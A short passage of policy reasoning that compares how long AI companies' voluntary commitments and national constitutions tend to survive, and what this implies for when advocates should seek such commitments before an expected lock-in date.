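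The historical record is more useful for the years before a permanent institution exists, because an early choice must still be in force when someone builds the institution that could preserve it. The small sample of AI companies' commitments implied a half-life of roughly four years, which gives a commitment a 42 percent chance of surviving 5 years and a 3 percent chance of surviving 20. With a constitution's half-life, the chances of surviving 5 and 20 years are 83 and 48 percent.

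This complicates the advice to act as early as possible. If lock-in will happen on a known date, an advocate who wins a company commitment five years beforehand is about 13 times as likely to see it preserved as one who wins it 20 years beforehand. Acting earlier is better only if commitments become much harder to win as the date approaches, or if an early commitment helps produce later ones.
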